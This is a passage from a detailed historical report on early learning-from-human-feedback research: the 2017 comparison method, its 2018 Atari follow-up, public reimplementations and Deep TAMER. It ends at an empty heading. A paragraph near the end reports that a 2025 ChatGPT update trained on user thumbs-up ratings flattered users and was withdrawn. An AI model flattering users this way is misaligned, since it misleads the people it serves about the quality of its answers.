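The published accounts say little about how the 2017 authors divided the work. Amodei once described the paper to Wiblin as one "that Paul and I wrote", and later named all six authors. The Foresight Institute's profile *Jan Leike* says that Leike "prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback" while at DeepMind. In *24* (Filan, 2023), a podcast episode about Leike's later work, the host says he spent four years at DeepMind on that method and a successor before joining OpenAI in early 2021. These statements are compatible, because several people can build early versions of a joint project, but they don't show who wrote the program behind the published results.

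The 2017 contractors were instructed to contact "@tom" on Slack if they ran out of clips for more than a few minutes. This was presumably Tom Brown, so he probably ran at least part of the system that collected the human comparisons. Brown had left OpenAI by the end of 2017. The 2018 group thanks Ashwin Kakarla, Ethel Morgan and Yannis Assael for help in setting up the human experiments, and the 2017 paper mentions none of them. New people therefore seem to have organised the human side of the second study. They still drew on the first study, because the 2018 contractors received the same basic instruction as in 2017, to judge only what happens in the clip.

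The three shared authors may not have written much of the 2018 program. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that research engineers at DeepMind work with researchers on implementation, which leaves the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He added that researchers must be able to program but don't necessarily do much of it. So the shared authorship is good evidence that ideas and advice carried over, but weaker evidence that the same people wrote both programs.

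### The settings side by side

Both papers have long appendices, which make it possible to check what carried over. The table covers the Atari experiments.

| Setting | 2017 paper | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward model | Four frames of 84 × 84 pixels | Same |
| Image-processing layers | Four, with filters 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide | Same |
| Step between filter positions | 3, 2, 1 and 1 pixels | Same |
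| Filters in each of these layers | 16 | Same |
| Units in the last hidden layer | 64 | Same |
| Length of a clip | 25 steps | Same |
| Comparisons before the main training | 500 | Same |
| Constant in the schedule for later comparisons | 5 million | Same |
| Assumed share of random answers | 10% | Same |
| Standard deviation of predicted rewards | 0.05 | Same |
| Share of comparisons kept for validation | 1/e, or about 37% | Same |
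| Desired ratio of validation loss to training loss | 1.1 to 1.5 | Same |
| Score on the screen | Black box over it | Same |
| End of a game | Hidden from the agent, with a penalty except in Pong | Same |
| RL algorithm | Policy gradient (A2C) | Deep Q-network, usually with demonstrations |
| Number of reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Choice of clips | Largest disagreement among the models | Random |
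| Dropout setting | 0.5 | 0.8, applied to whole channels |
| Comparisons in the training data | Latest 3,000 | All |
| Training of the reward model | In parallel with the agent | In turns with the agent |

A few of these settings need explaining. The constant of 5 million controls how quickly the requests for comparisons thin out. After $T$ steps of training, the rate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

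The rate starts at its full value, falls to half after 5 million steps and to one eleventh after 50 million, when training ends. $T$ is in frames in the 2017 appendix and in agent steps in the 2018 appendix. An agent step covers four frames, so the two curves may differ in practice although the constant is the same.

The validation comparisons are for detecting overfitting, where a reward model memorises the answers it has seen and predicts new ones badly. In both papers, the program compares the loss on these comparisons with the loss on the training data. If the validation loss is more than 50% higher, the program increases the penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder. If it is less than 10% higher, the program reduces the penalty. Dropout also discourages memorising, by switching off random parts of the network during training.

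Ibarz and colleagues added two more safeguards of this kind, random noise on the images and a penalty on large predicted rewards. They also trained the reward model far more intensively. Each of their rounds used 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons for every 100,000 agent steps, or one comparison per step, whereas the 2017 program typically processed one for every ten steps. Since the data set held only a few thousand comparisons, the 2018 reward model was trained on each one many more times and could more easily memorise them, which may be why the group added the safeguards.

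Not all of the second group's changes were new. The group used a single reward model and random clips, a variant the first group had already tested.

### Why arbitrary numbers are good evidence

Two groups facing the same problem can easily have the same idea. A shared formula is also weak evidence that one borrowed from the other, because anyone looking for a standard way to turn comparisons into scores would soon find Bradley and Terry's.

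An arbitrary number is different, because nothing in the problem leads to it. Suppose a stranger designing the same system had five equally sensible options for each of six settings, such as the number of filters or the first batch of comparisons. The chance of matching all six by luck would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{15{,}625}$$

Five options is only an illustrative figure, but the chance of coincidence falls quickly with every further match. Matches on settings that the whole field uses aren't evidence of borrowing. Atari researchers commonly shrank the screen to 84 × 84 pixels and stacked four frames because DeepMind's earlier agents had done so, and someone who hadn't read the 2017 paper would probably have done the same.

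Some of the other numbers could have been different. In the 2017 paper, the constant in the schedule was 5 million for Atari but 2 million for the robots, and the predicted rewards had a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari but 1 for the robots. The first group chose 0.05 so that it could keep the usual settings of its policy-gradient algorithm on Atari. That reason didn't apply to the 2018 agents, which used a different algorithm and learning rate. Ibarz and colleagues say they chose the value empirically and that it matters for stable training. They may well have tested several values, but they probably started from the 2017 one.

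The validation share is even more telling. In 2017, each of the three reward models trained on its own random sample of the data. From $n$ comparisons, the program drew $n$ times and could draw the same one repeatedly. The chance that it never drew a particular comparison is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

This kind of sampling therefore leaves about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons unused by each model, and these make a convenient validation set. The 2017 group probably chose the fraction for this reason, although it doesn't explain the choice. The 2018 group had only one reward model and describes no such sampling, but it also held out 1/e of the data. A team starting from scratch would more likely have picked a round figure such as 10% or 20%, so the 2018 group seems to have kept the 2017 fraction without the original reason for it.

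The 2018 paper also reused wording from the 2017 one. Their appendices share 32 consecutive words about the end of a game, including an unexplained exception for Pong. Both papers also use nearly the same sentence to compare the reward model to the Elo ratings used in chess. That sentence is in the 2017 preprint but not in the shorter conference version, so the 2018 group must have worked from the preprint or a draft of it.

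The 2018 group acknowledges that it drew on the 2017 work, and the numbers only confirm this. They would be more useful for assessing a paper that claimed to have reached the method independently and cited the 2017 work only in passing or not at all.

### Whether the code carried over

Neither paper says whether the 2018 group used the 2017 program, and the shared settings don't show whether it did. The 2017 paper gives all of those settings in its main text or appendix, so a reader without the code could have copied them. The shared settings prove that the 2018 design derives from the 2017 one, but the 2018 group could have worked from the program, the paper or both.

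The reward model's training settings could be more revealing. Ibarz and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 16 comparisons and a penalty on large weights that started at 0.0001. The 2017 paper gives none of these values. If the original Atari program used the same ones, the 2018 group probably had the code or help from someone who knew it. But one of the 2017 authors released a public implementation, so the group could have got code without a private exchange.

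The group could have copied the 2017 reward model, but large parts of the program must have been new. In 2017, the agent, the collection of comparisons and the reward model all ran at the same time, each at its own pace, whereas the 2018 program worked in rounds. The 2018 agent also needed a replay buffer with recalculated rewards, which the 2017 algorithm did not need.

### How independent the evidence is

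There is a reasonable case that the 2018 paper was partly independent of the 2017 one. It had three new authors, including the first author, and new people helped to organise the human experiments. Its agents played three additional games and trained on new comparisons. They also learned by a different method, a deep Q-network. Christiano and his co-authors had favoured policy-gradient algorithms because they wanted a method that could cope with the learned reward changing during training. The deep Q-network was a real test of that concern, since its estimates of future reward go out of date whenever the reward model changes.

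Most of the 2018 results don't help judge this case, because those agents also had demonstrations. The fair comparison is with the agents that learned from human comparisons alone, a setup that Ibarz and colleagues describe as the 2017 one with a different RL algorithm. They list average scores for the six games that both papers cover.

| Game | 2018, 6,800 comparisons | 2017, 5,500 comparisons | 2018, 3,400 comparisons | 2017, 3,300 comparisons |
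|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

The 2018 scores come from synthetic comparisons. The 2017 scores must as well, because the 2017 agent trained on human comparisons did learn to play Enduro.

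Enduro shows the largest contrast, but the change of RL algorithm accounts for it. The 2017 algorithm had struggled with this game even when trained on the true score, and only with human comparisons did it roughly match a deep Q-network trained on the true score. Once the 2018 group switched to a deep Q-network, synthetic comparisons were enough. The number of comparisons can't explain the difference, since 3,400 synthetic comparisons in 2018 produced a score of 1,400 and 3,300 in 2017 produced nothing.

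On BeamRider the 2017 agents did much better, scoring 10,000 against 3,000 or 4,000 for the 2018 agents. The RL algorithm is a plausible cause here too. DQfD scored only 5,170 on this game even with the true score and demonstrations, so agents of this type seem to do poorly on it whatever reward they learn from. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences between the two sets of results to the algorithm, and the evidence from these two games supports them. But the number of reward models, the choice of clips, the dropout and the amount of training also changed, and any of these could have contributed.

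Breakout is the most encouraging result. In their 2017 announcement, Leike and colleagues said the system "failed to work at all" on Breakout and Qbert. The 2018 agents reached 100 on Breakout with the larger budget, so a few thousand comparisons can be enough to learn the game reasonably well, though scores varied widely between runs.

The results for the other games are less clear. Pong and Seaquest scores were nearly the same in both papers. On Qbert, the 2018 agents scored higher than the 2017 agents with the smaller budget of comparisons and much lower with the larger one. Their average fell from 7,800 to 5,800 when they received twice as many comparisons. The 2018 agents also did worse on BeamRider with more comparisons. Each average covers only three runs, so chance could account for some of these differences.

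The repetition makes the 2017 result more credible. The method still worked after the team replaced the RL algorithm, removed two of the three reward models and picked clips at random, so it didn't depend on a lucky combination of those parts. A deep Q-network also worked, despite the concern about changing rewards. The differences in scores suggest that the team did more than rerun the old program, which should have given similar scores on every game.

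The repetition is a much weaker check on the parts that stayed the same. Both groups used the same reward network, clip length and way of hiding information from the agent. If the first group had overlooked some clue to the score on the screen, the second could easily have overlooked it too. In Seaquest, the 2018 agents never learned to surface, partly because of a rule from the 2017 paper that hid the ends of games. A team that had worked out its own way of hiding them might have avoided the problem or discovered the rule's effect earlier.

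People who worked on the first paper also have an interest in the second one succeeding. The 2018 group doesn't seem to have hidden bad results, since it reported three games on which human comparisons clearly did worse and listed seven ideas that had failed. But its members already believed in the approach, had seen it work and could ask the original authors for advice when training went wrong. Their success therefore doesn't show that an outside group could have made the method work from the published description.

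The largest gap is that the 2018 group used human comparisons only for agents that also had demonstrations. Its agents without demonstrations learned entirely from synthetic comparisons. The 2018 paper therefore added no evidence for the central claim of the 2017 paper, that people with no technical training could teach an agent to play Atari games just by choosing between clips. The only evidence for that claim was still a single run on each of seven games.

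## Two public implementations, one by a co-author and one by an outsider

For the first few weeks, people outside the two labs had only the paper to work from. OpenAI then released a program, RL-Teacher, on 3 August 2017. In 2018 Matthew Rahtz, who had no part in the original work, published another program, which he had built from the paper as a side project. RL-Teacher came from inside the first group, so it can't be independent of that group. Rahtz's program tests whether an outsider could make the method work from the published description, a question the 2018 Atari paper left open.

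### What RL-Teacher contained

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (2017) presented RL-Teacher as an open-source version of the lab's interface for training agents with occasional human feedback. The release included a reward model that works with any agent, example agents, and a web page where people compare clips. The agents came with a choice of three ready-made RL algorithms. According to OpenAI, everything else took fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, so the human-feedback part of the method is quite small once a working RL algorithm is available.

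The documentation of *rl-teacher*, the project's name on GitHub, takes a new user through three stages. The user first trains an agent on the simulator's own reward to check the installation, then trains one with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and finally trains one with human comparisons. In the human example, the user teaches a robot arm to spin anticlockwise. The program records clips of random movement, then waits until the user has compared 175 pairs. It trains the reward model on those answers, starts training the agent, and prompts the user for another comparison every few seconds.

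These numbers match the 2017 robot experiments, which used up to 1,400 synthetic comparisons or 700 human ones and collected a quarter of them (175 out of 700) before training. The schedule for later requests is different. Christiano and colleagues reduced the rate of requests for the robots to a half after 2 million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. RL-Teacher's documentation describes an exponential decline for synthetic comparisons. If that rate also halved over the first 2 million frames, it would fall to 1/512 after 18 million, and the reward model would get almost no corrections late in training. RL-Teacher may therefore not be exactly the program that produced the published results.

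RL-Teacher also supports only the MuJoCo robots, although its documentation describes the components as implementing the full system in the paper. The release left out the reward model that learned from raw Atari images, which was the new step in 2017. An outsider could use RL-Teacher to check the robot results but still had to write the Atari part.

The release added little evidence that the method works. It came with videos of trained robots, including a two-legged walker dancing ballet and a cheetah tap-dancing, but all the videos were cherry-picked, according to the documentation.

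### Who wrote it, and the version for Atari

RL-Teacher belongs to the GitHub account "nottombrown", a name that also appears in Tom Brown's email address on the 2017 preprint. SourcePulse's *Tom Brown*, a directory page about his public code, lists it as his project. In the *rl-teacher* documentation, Brown thanks Christiano and Amodei for designing the system and encouraging an open-source version. He credits Max Harms with "substantial portions" of the code. Harms integrated and tuned one of the RL algorithms, added many features and trained the ballet dancer. Catherine Olsson improved the documentation, and Kevin Frans supplied a fast version of the policy-gradient algorithm that the 2017 group used on the robots.

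Harms was neither an author of the 2017 paper nor one of the nine people it thanks for reading drafts. But Harms worked on the first group's design with one of its members, so by this report's tests RL-Teacher is a continuation of that group's work rather than a reproduction.

Harms also wrote a separate Atari version, which sorts clips with a red-black tree, a standard data structure that keeps items in order and lets a new one be placed in a few steps. The person compares the new clip with one near the middle of the order, then with one near the middle of whichever half it belongs in, better or worse, and so on until the clip has a place.

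The 2017 method treats every comparison separately, so 4,000 comparisons can cover up to 8,000 different clips. Sorting 500 clips would take about as many comparisons, or eight per clip, but the finished order would imply an answer for all 124,750 pairs. However, if a person gets 5% of comparisons wrong, about a third of the clips will be judged wrongly at least once while being placed, and each of those clips then implies wrong answers about others. Sorting therefore suits synthetic comparisons better than human ones, unless the program allows for errors.

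### Who used RL-Teacher

The clearest case is an Australian paper, *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020), which lets the judge say how strongly one clip is better than another. The front page of its code, *RLHPS*, under the account kaichiuwong, describes the code as "based on the implementation" of the 2017 paper. The page also repeats the opening of RL-Teacher's documentation nearly word for word, including the suggestion of teaching the walker ballet, so the group almost certainly started from Brown's program.

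As a baseline, Cao and colleagues also trained five MuJoCo robots with ordinary comparisons of the 2017 kind. With 1,400 comparisons, the swimmer earned a reward of about 300, against 150 for the same RL algorithm trained on the true reward. On the cheetah, both methods reached between 3,000 and 3,500. This fits the 2017 finding that a learned reward can match or slightly beat the true one on the robots. But if the group kept RL-Teacher's reward model, it also kept any bugs in that model. The results also give little evidence about human judgement, because the group used a program to imitate a person's preferences from the true reward, and its labelling page showed the rewards next to the clips.

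RL-Teacher stores its clips in Google's cloud, so each user needs an account and a public folder there. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) complain that an existing human interface for the 2017 algorithm is hard to set up and run efficiently because it uses Google's cloud, a description that fits RL-Teacher. They also tested the 2017 method with human participants, using the 2017 paper's network design and settings, and probably ran it with Brown's program.

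Their study provides human evidence of a kind that the 2018 Atari paper lacked. Twenty people with no experience of these robots each spent 30 minutes comparing clips, at an average of 8.7 comparisons a minute, or about 260 each. In a separate session of the same length, they rated single clips as good or bad. Seven of them taught the cheetah to run, and every cheetah trained on comparisons ended with a positive score. Six tried to teach the hopping robot a backflip, and the best result was a recognisable flip, although the 2017 group had used about 900 comparisons for its backflip. White and colleagues were promoting ratings as the better method, so they had no incentive to make comparisons look good. The evidence is still limited to the robots, and the group's own expert got better results than the participants.

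Some groups wrote their own program. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) re-implemented the 2017 method with a newer RL algorithm in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from preferences. White and colleagues point out that this program accepts only synthetic comparisons. In 2023, anyone who wanted people to make the comparisons still had few options besides the 2017 code.

### What Rahtz reproduced

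In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) says he had seen people recommend reproducing papers as a way to improve at machine learning. He chose the 2017 paper because he found it one of the most interesting results of the year. His program reached three goals of increasing difficulty.

The easiest task was one Rahtz designed himself, in which the agent moves a dot to the centre of a square and a program supplies the comparisons. He warns others who design such a task to check whether its reward depends on the agent's current action or only on what the agent has already seen. The 2017 reward model for Atari takes the last four screen images as input, but not the action, so it can't learn a reward that depends on the current action.

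Rahtz next trained an agent to play Pong, again with synthetic comparisons. After up to ten hours of training, the agent beat the computer opponent every time. Rahtz noticed that the reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic comparisons depended only on points. This fits the 2017 group's explanation of why a learned reward can help an agent.

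For the last goal, an agent learned from human comparisons to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, one of the behaviours that the 2017 group had taught without a score. Collecting 500 comparisons of random driving took about an hour, training the reward model on them took half an hour, and training the agent took another hour, while comparisons continued. The 2017 group had used about 1,300 comparisons for the same behaviour.

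But Rahtz made the game easier. The 2017 agent had trouble when the background changed, so he added a time limit that ended the game before the weather changed. He also pointed out that the comparisons covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so the reward model might have memorised the answers. The Enduro result shows that the whole loop worked with a person in it, but it is weak evidence that a deep network can generalise from human comparisons to unfamiliar situations, which the harder Atari games require.

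### Eight months and $850

Rahtz had expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took about eight, partly because other things came up. Getting the first version to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing it.

Rahtz spent about $850 on computing, $650 of it on Google's cloud service and $200 on a smaller company, FloydHub. This paid for 442 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU-core hours, and he also used his university's cluster. The 2017 group had estimated the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25, so Rahtz spent enough for 34 such runs. That estimate covered a run of a finished program, whereas most of the money in a reproduction goes on runs that fail.

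Near the end, Rahtz discovered that even a working setup often failed. He reran the job that had first solved the dot task three times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and only one of the reruns succeeded. Testing each idea therefore required several runs, and each Pong run took ten hours and cost about $5. Repeating runs is still more expensive with human comparisons, which may be why the 2017 group reported only one human run per task. Rahtz's version left out several of the 2017 group's safeguards, so his failures don't show how often the group's program would have failed, but they are a good reason not to rely on single runs.

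### The bug that took months to find

After Rahtz finished the basic program, training failed for a couple of months because of two mistakes in normalisation, which means rescaling numbers to a standard range. Rahtz had normalised the screen images for the agent's neural network but forgotten to do so for the reward model's. The program also normalised the predicted rewards incorrectly.

The reward model predicted the comparisons accurately, so there was no obvious sign of trouble. But accuracy only measures whether the model gives the better clip the higher total. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 100.1 for a good step and 99.9 for a bad one. It will rank the clips correctly, but an agent that receives these numbers directly gets almost the same reward whatever it does. Subtracting the average of 100 and dividing by the typical deviation of 0.1 turns them into +1 and −1, which an agent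 can learn from easily. The 2017 group did this routinely and mentioned it only briefly in its paper.

Rahtz found the cause almost by accident. Training on the dot task improved greatly when he gave the reward model the difference between successive images instead of the images themselves, and he wanted to know why. Subtracting one image from the next zeroes out everything that doesn't move, including the background. This suggested that the raw size of the background's pixel values was the problem.

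The published description wasn't really at fault, because according to the 2017 appendix the reward model's images are the same as the agent's, and a reader who followed this exactly would have normalised both. But Rahtz couldn't tell from the paper where his program departed from it. With a working version to run next to his own, he could have compared the numbers at each stage and would probably have found the difference much sooner.

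### What he left out

Rahtz's program works without several parts of the 2017 method. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later took over his code and list these missing parts in the documentation of their version. The 2018 Atari team made some of the same changes.

| 2017 method | Rahtz's program | 2018 Atari paper |
|---|---|---|
| Three reward models, averaged | One | One |
| Pairs of clips chosen by disagreement among the models | Random pairs | Random pairs |
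| Dropout and an adjustable penalty on large weights | Dropout only | Both, plus two further safeguards |
| Fewer comparisons as training goes on | Constant rate | Fewer as training goes on |
| Allowance for 10% random answers | None | Same as in 2017 |

The strongest case is against the three reward models. Two programs worked without them. Rahtz's early experiments also suggested that training succeeded more often with randomly chosen clips, which fits the 2017 group's results on some tasks.

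The only evidence on the other omissions is Rahtz's, from a dot environment, Pong and a simplified Enduro. Pong was among the easiest games for the 2017 and 2018 agents too. The weight penalty guards against memorising, which does little harm when a few hundred comparisons cover most of what can happen. The declining rate mainly saves human time over long runs. Either could matter more on Seaquest or Montezuma's Revenge, which Rahtz didn't try.

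He left out the allowance for random answers because he didn't see how to implement it in a way that would affect training. The paper explains it in words and gives no formula. The formula is short, though, and it does affect training. Let $d$ be the predicted total for the clip the human chose minus the total for the other clip. The model then gives the human's choice a probability of $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and training increases $d$ with a force equal to the slope of the loss:

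$$\text{without the allowance: } 1-P \qquad\qquad \text{with it: } \frac{0.9\,P(1-P)}{0.05+0.9\,P}$$

When the model rates the two clips equally, $d$ is 0 and the force is 0.50 without the allowance and 0.45 with it. If the human picks a clip that the model rates 3 points lower, the forces are 0.95 and 0.44. At 10 points lower, they are 1.00 and 0.0008. The program in effect ignores such an answer as a mistake, whereas Rahtz's reward model kept adjusting to fit it.

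The difference would hardly show in his tasks, because synthetic comparisons contain no mistakes and a careful person comparing cars in Enduro probably makes few. The allowance for mistakes is more useful with answers like those of the contractors in the 2018 study, who got 5% to 10% of their comparisons wrong.

Another omission had a larger effect than any of these. Rahtz's program originally applied dropout by switching off different parts of the reward model for the two clips in a pair. While tidying up his code, he made it switch off the same parts for both. This "completely broke training", although the reward model predicted comparisons as accurately as before. He reports no explanation. The 2017 appendix gives the dropout rate but doesn't say whether to switch off the same parts for both clips, so a reader could follow it faithfully and get either result.

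### How independent the reproduction was

Rahtz set out to rebuild a method he had read about, and he never suggested that he had come up with it independently. His success therefore can't show how soon anyone else would have thought of it.

Rahtz's implementation has a much better claim to independence. He names the paper and OpenAI's post about it as his sources and thanks two people, neither of them a 2017 author, for comments on a draft of his account. He mentions neither RL-Teacher nor any contact with the authors. He could have looked at RL-Teacher, which was public for at least six of the eight months, but his program is very different. It plays Atari games, while RL-Teacher trains robots, and it collects comparisons in a command-line window instead of on a web page. His unanswered question about random answers also suggests that he had no contact with the authors, since any of them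 could have explained the point briefly.

Rahtz did borrow the agent. Its code comes from Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of RL algorithms, and uses the same algorithm as the 2017 Atari experiments. The reward model and the collection of comparisons are still his own work, but an important part of the system came from one of the two labs that had invented the method. Rahtz advises others not to write the RL algorithm themselves when it is one component of a larger system, because they will never know whether a bug is in the algorithm or in the rest of the system. He also recommends code by John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher, as a reference for normalisation.

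The evidence is also independent, though limited. Rahtz ran his own experiments, and the comparisons for Enduro did not come from the first group. He had less reason than the 2018 team to want the method to succeed, and he reported his failures in unusual detail. The reproduction is therefore independent in both respects, though the idea was not his own. Its success makes it more credible that the method works on easy tasks, but it doesn't show how well the method works on the harder Atari games or with comparisons from people who don't know the system.

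The project also gives a rough measure of how much the paper conveyed. Working alone and part-time with public RL code, Rahtz got the method running without the original program and apparently without advice. He could also drop five features of the design, so the paper contained more than he needed for these tasks. Debugging still took most of his time, and the original code or a conversation with the authors could have shortened it. A team with experience in deep RL would probably have needed much less than eight months, since Rahtz was learning the field as he went.

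### The Berkeley version

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group, then built on Rahtz's program. It made its own copy in November 2019, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and Cody Wild did most of the rewriting in spring 2020. Rahtz had built his program around three tasks and one RL algorithm. The Berkeley version is a layer between any game with a visual display and any standard RL algorithm, and it replaces the game's own reward with the learned one. Users can also start from an agent already trained by imitation, much as the 2018 Atari team did.

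By then Brown's RL-Teacher had been public for more than two years, but it didn't support learning from images, which the Berkeley group wanted to do. Public code for the Atari experiments remained useful long afterwards. *DIY RLHF*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, provides another program that runs the whole process on Atari games, to help newcomers learn the technique.

The Berkeley version kept all of Rahtz's omissions, and its code is still mostly his apart from the new layer. Researchers who use it therefore also train a single reward model with no allowance for random answers, and their work doesn't count as another reproduction from the paper.

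## Deep TAMER, which used human ratings instead of comparisons

RL-Teacher and Rahtz's program both started from the 2017 paper, but *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar result from a different starting point. It appeared in September 2017, about three months after that paper, and described an agent that learned an Atari game from screen images and human feedback, without using the game's score. A person watched the agent play and rated what it was doing by signalling approval or disapproval. Three of the four authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. The fourth, Peter Stone, was at the University of Texas at Austin, where he had helped develop the method's predecessor, TAMER, nearly ten years earlier.

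### The original TAMER

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008) introduced it in *TAMER* with an agent that learned Tetris, and Knox and Stone (2009) gave a fuller account in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict the signal for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

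$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

If the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. The agent usually doesn't need random exploration, because a trainer who keeps disapproving of a bad action eventually pushes the action's predicted rating below that of another, which the agent then tries.

The agent never adds up future rewards, which is the main difference from the 2017 method. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while action B earns nothing now and 5 on the next step. An RL agent learns to choose B, because 0 + 5 is more than 1. A TAMER agent compares only the predicted ratings of A and B, so it chooses B only if the trainer foresaw the later gain and rated B higher. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer does this, so a rating already reflects an action's long-term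 effects and summing ratings would waste computation. On its project page, the University of Texas at Austin describes this as a discount factor of 0, meaning that future ratings count for nothing.

Learning is fast because the program only has to predict the trainer's ratings, but the trainer has to consider each action's long-term effects. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledged that algorithms pursuing long-term reward are harder to design but easier on the trainer when they work.

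In Tetris, nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game. The best rival methods, which learned from the game itself, had made no progress after a hundred games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

### What the deep version added

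The original model was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen for each task. *Deep TAMER* instead uses a neural network that works from the screen. Its first author, Garrett Warnell, says in an Army press article that the new version no longer needs this expert programmer (Conant, 2018, *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*).

Two successive screens of 160 × 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of key presses. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network in advance, without human feedback. They recorded screens from random play and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each input to 100 numbers and the other reconstructs the input from them. They then froze the compressing network, which has about 76,000 parameters. They used the ratings to train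 only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions, about 2,000 parameters in all.

The program also reuses every rating. Trainers gave a rating about once every 25 steps, or roughly 1,000 in a session. The network learns from each rating as it arrives and, every ten steps, from a sample of stored ratings.

### Matching a late signal to the right action

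The game runs at about 20 steps a second, so by the time a person reacts to something, the agent has moved on. Knox and Stone had dealt with this by assuming a probability distribution $p$ for the delay between an action and the trainer's signal. For a signal at time $t_f$, a step that lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$ gets a weight equal to the probability that the trainer meant that step:

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

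Deep TAMER treats every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. A signal 10 seconds into the game therefore applies to everything the agent did between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds. This covers 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. If $h$ is the signal, training minimises

$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Most of those 76 steps may have had nothing to do with the trainer's reaction, but Deep TAMER pushes the prediction for every one of them towards the same number. With a signal every 25 steps, about three signals cover each step, and the prediction settles near their average. Over a whole session, an irrelevant action receives both praise and blame, while an action that matters receives mostly one of them. Comparisons also leave it unclear which step mattered, but the 2017 loss depends only on each clip's total, so the network can divide that total among the steps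 in any way.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Warnell and colleagues chose the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Standard deep RL agents score 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training, probably because points are rare.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after seven minutes of training and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Warnell and colleagues plot these scores as curves and give no exact figures.

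Two deep RL algorithms that learned from the true score made no progress in the same fifteen minutes, as expected of methods that need millions of steps. The original TAMER, tested with five trainers, also failed. That comparison is rather unfair, because the researchers gave its linear model raw pixels instead of the hand-chosen features it was designed for. The result shows that learning from ratings of raw images requires a better model than a linear one, but not that the deep network beats a linear model with good features. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of reusing the ratings.

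Bowling probably suits this kind of training unusually well. Only a few decisions matter for each ball, and a person can see immediately whether the bowler is in a good position. In a game such as Seaquest, where the player steers and shoots continuously, a trainer would find it much harder to judge each action in time.

### Ratings of actions and comparisons of clips

| | 2017 Atari experiments | Deep TAMER |
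|---|---|---|
| Human signal | Choice between two recorded clips | Approval or disapproval during live play |
| Signals per agent | 5,500 | About 1,000 |
| Human time per agent | About 5 hours | 15 minutes, after 10 of practice |
| Agent's experience | More than 10 million steps | About 18,000 steps |
| Screen input | Four frames of 84 × 84 pixels | Two frames of 160 × 160 pixels |
| Part of the network trained on human judgement | All of it | The last layers |
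| What the agent maximises | Sum of predicted rewards | Predicted rating of the next action |
| Games | Seven | One |
| Human-trained agents per game | One | Nine |

Trainers in the bowling experiment gave about one rating a second, whereas the 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds for a comparison. A live trainer also already knows what is happening in the game. Christiano and colleagues found that people judging very short clips spent much of their time working out the situation. With single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

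The weakness of ratings is that their meaning can change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same behaviour earns less praise later. Zhang and colleagues, including Warnell and Stone, describe this pattern as diminishing returns in their 2021 survey. A trainer rewards an improvement generously, then stops rewarding it once the agent does it reliably. A model fitted to these ratings without adjustment learns that the behaviour has become worse. Also, some trainers mostly praise and others mostly punish, and silence can mean approval or disapproval depending on their instructions. Comparisons avoid much of this because the better of two clips remains better however good the agent has become.

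The 2017 group preferred comparisons partly because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but it never tested live ratings. In its experiment with scores, a program supplied the true total reward of each clip, so the robots' poor results don't show how well they would have learned from a person rating them live with two keys.

Live ratings also make the agent's learning depend on the trainer's pace. Christiano and colleagues objected to some earlier methods because the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, which they considered infeasible for games that take thousands of hours to learn. Deep TAMER shows that at least one Atari game can be learned in less time. A reward model has an advantage for longer games because the agent can keep learning from it while nobody is watching.

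Developers still use ratings to train chat assistants, with mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal for a ChatGPT update. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, and later said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

### How independent Deep TAMER was

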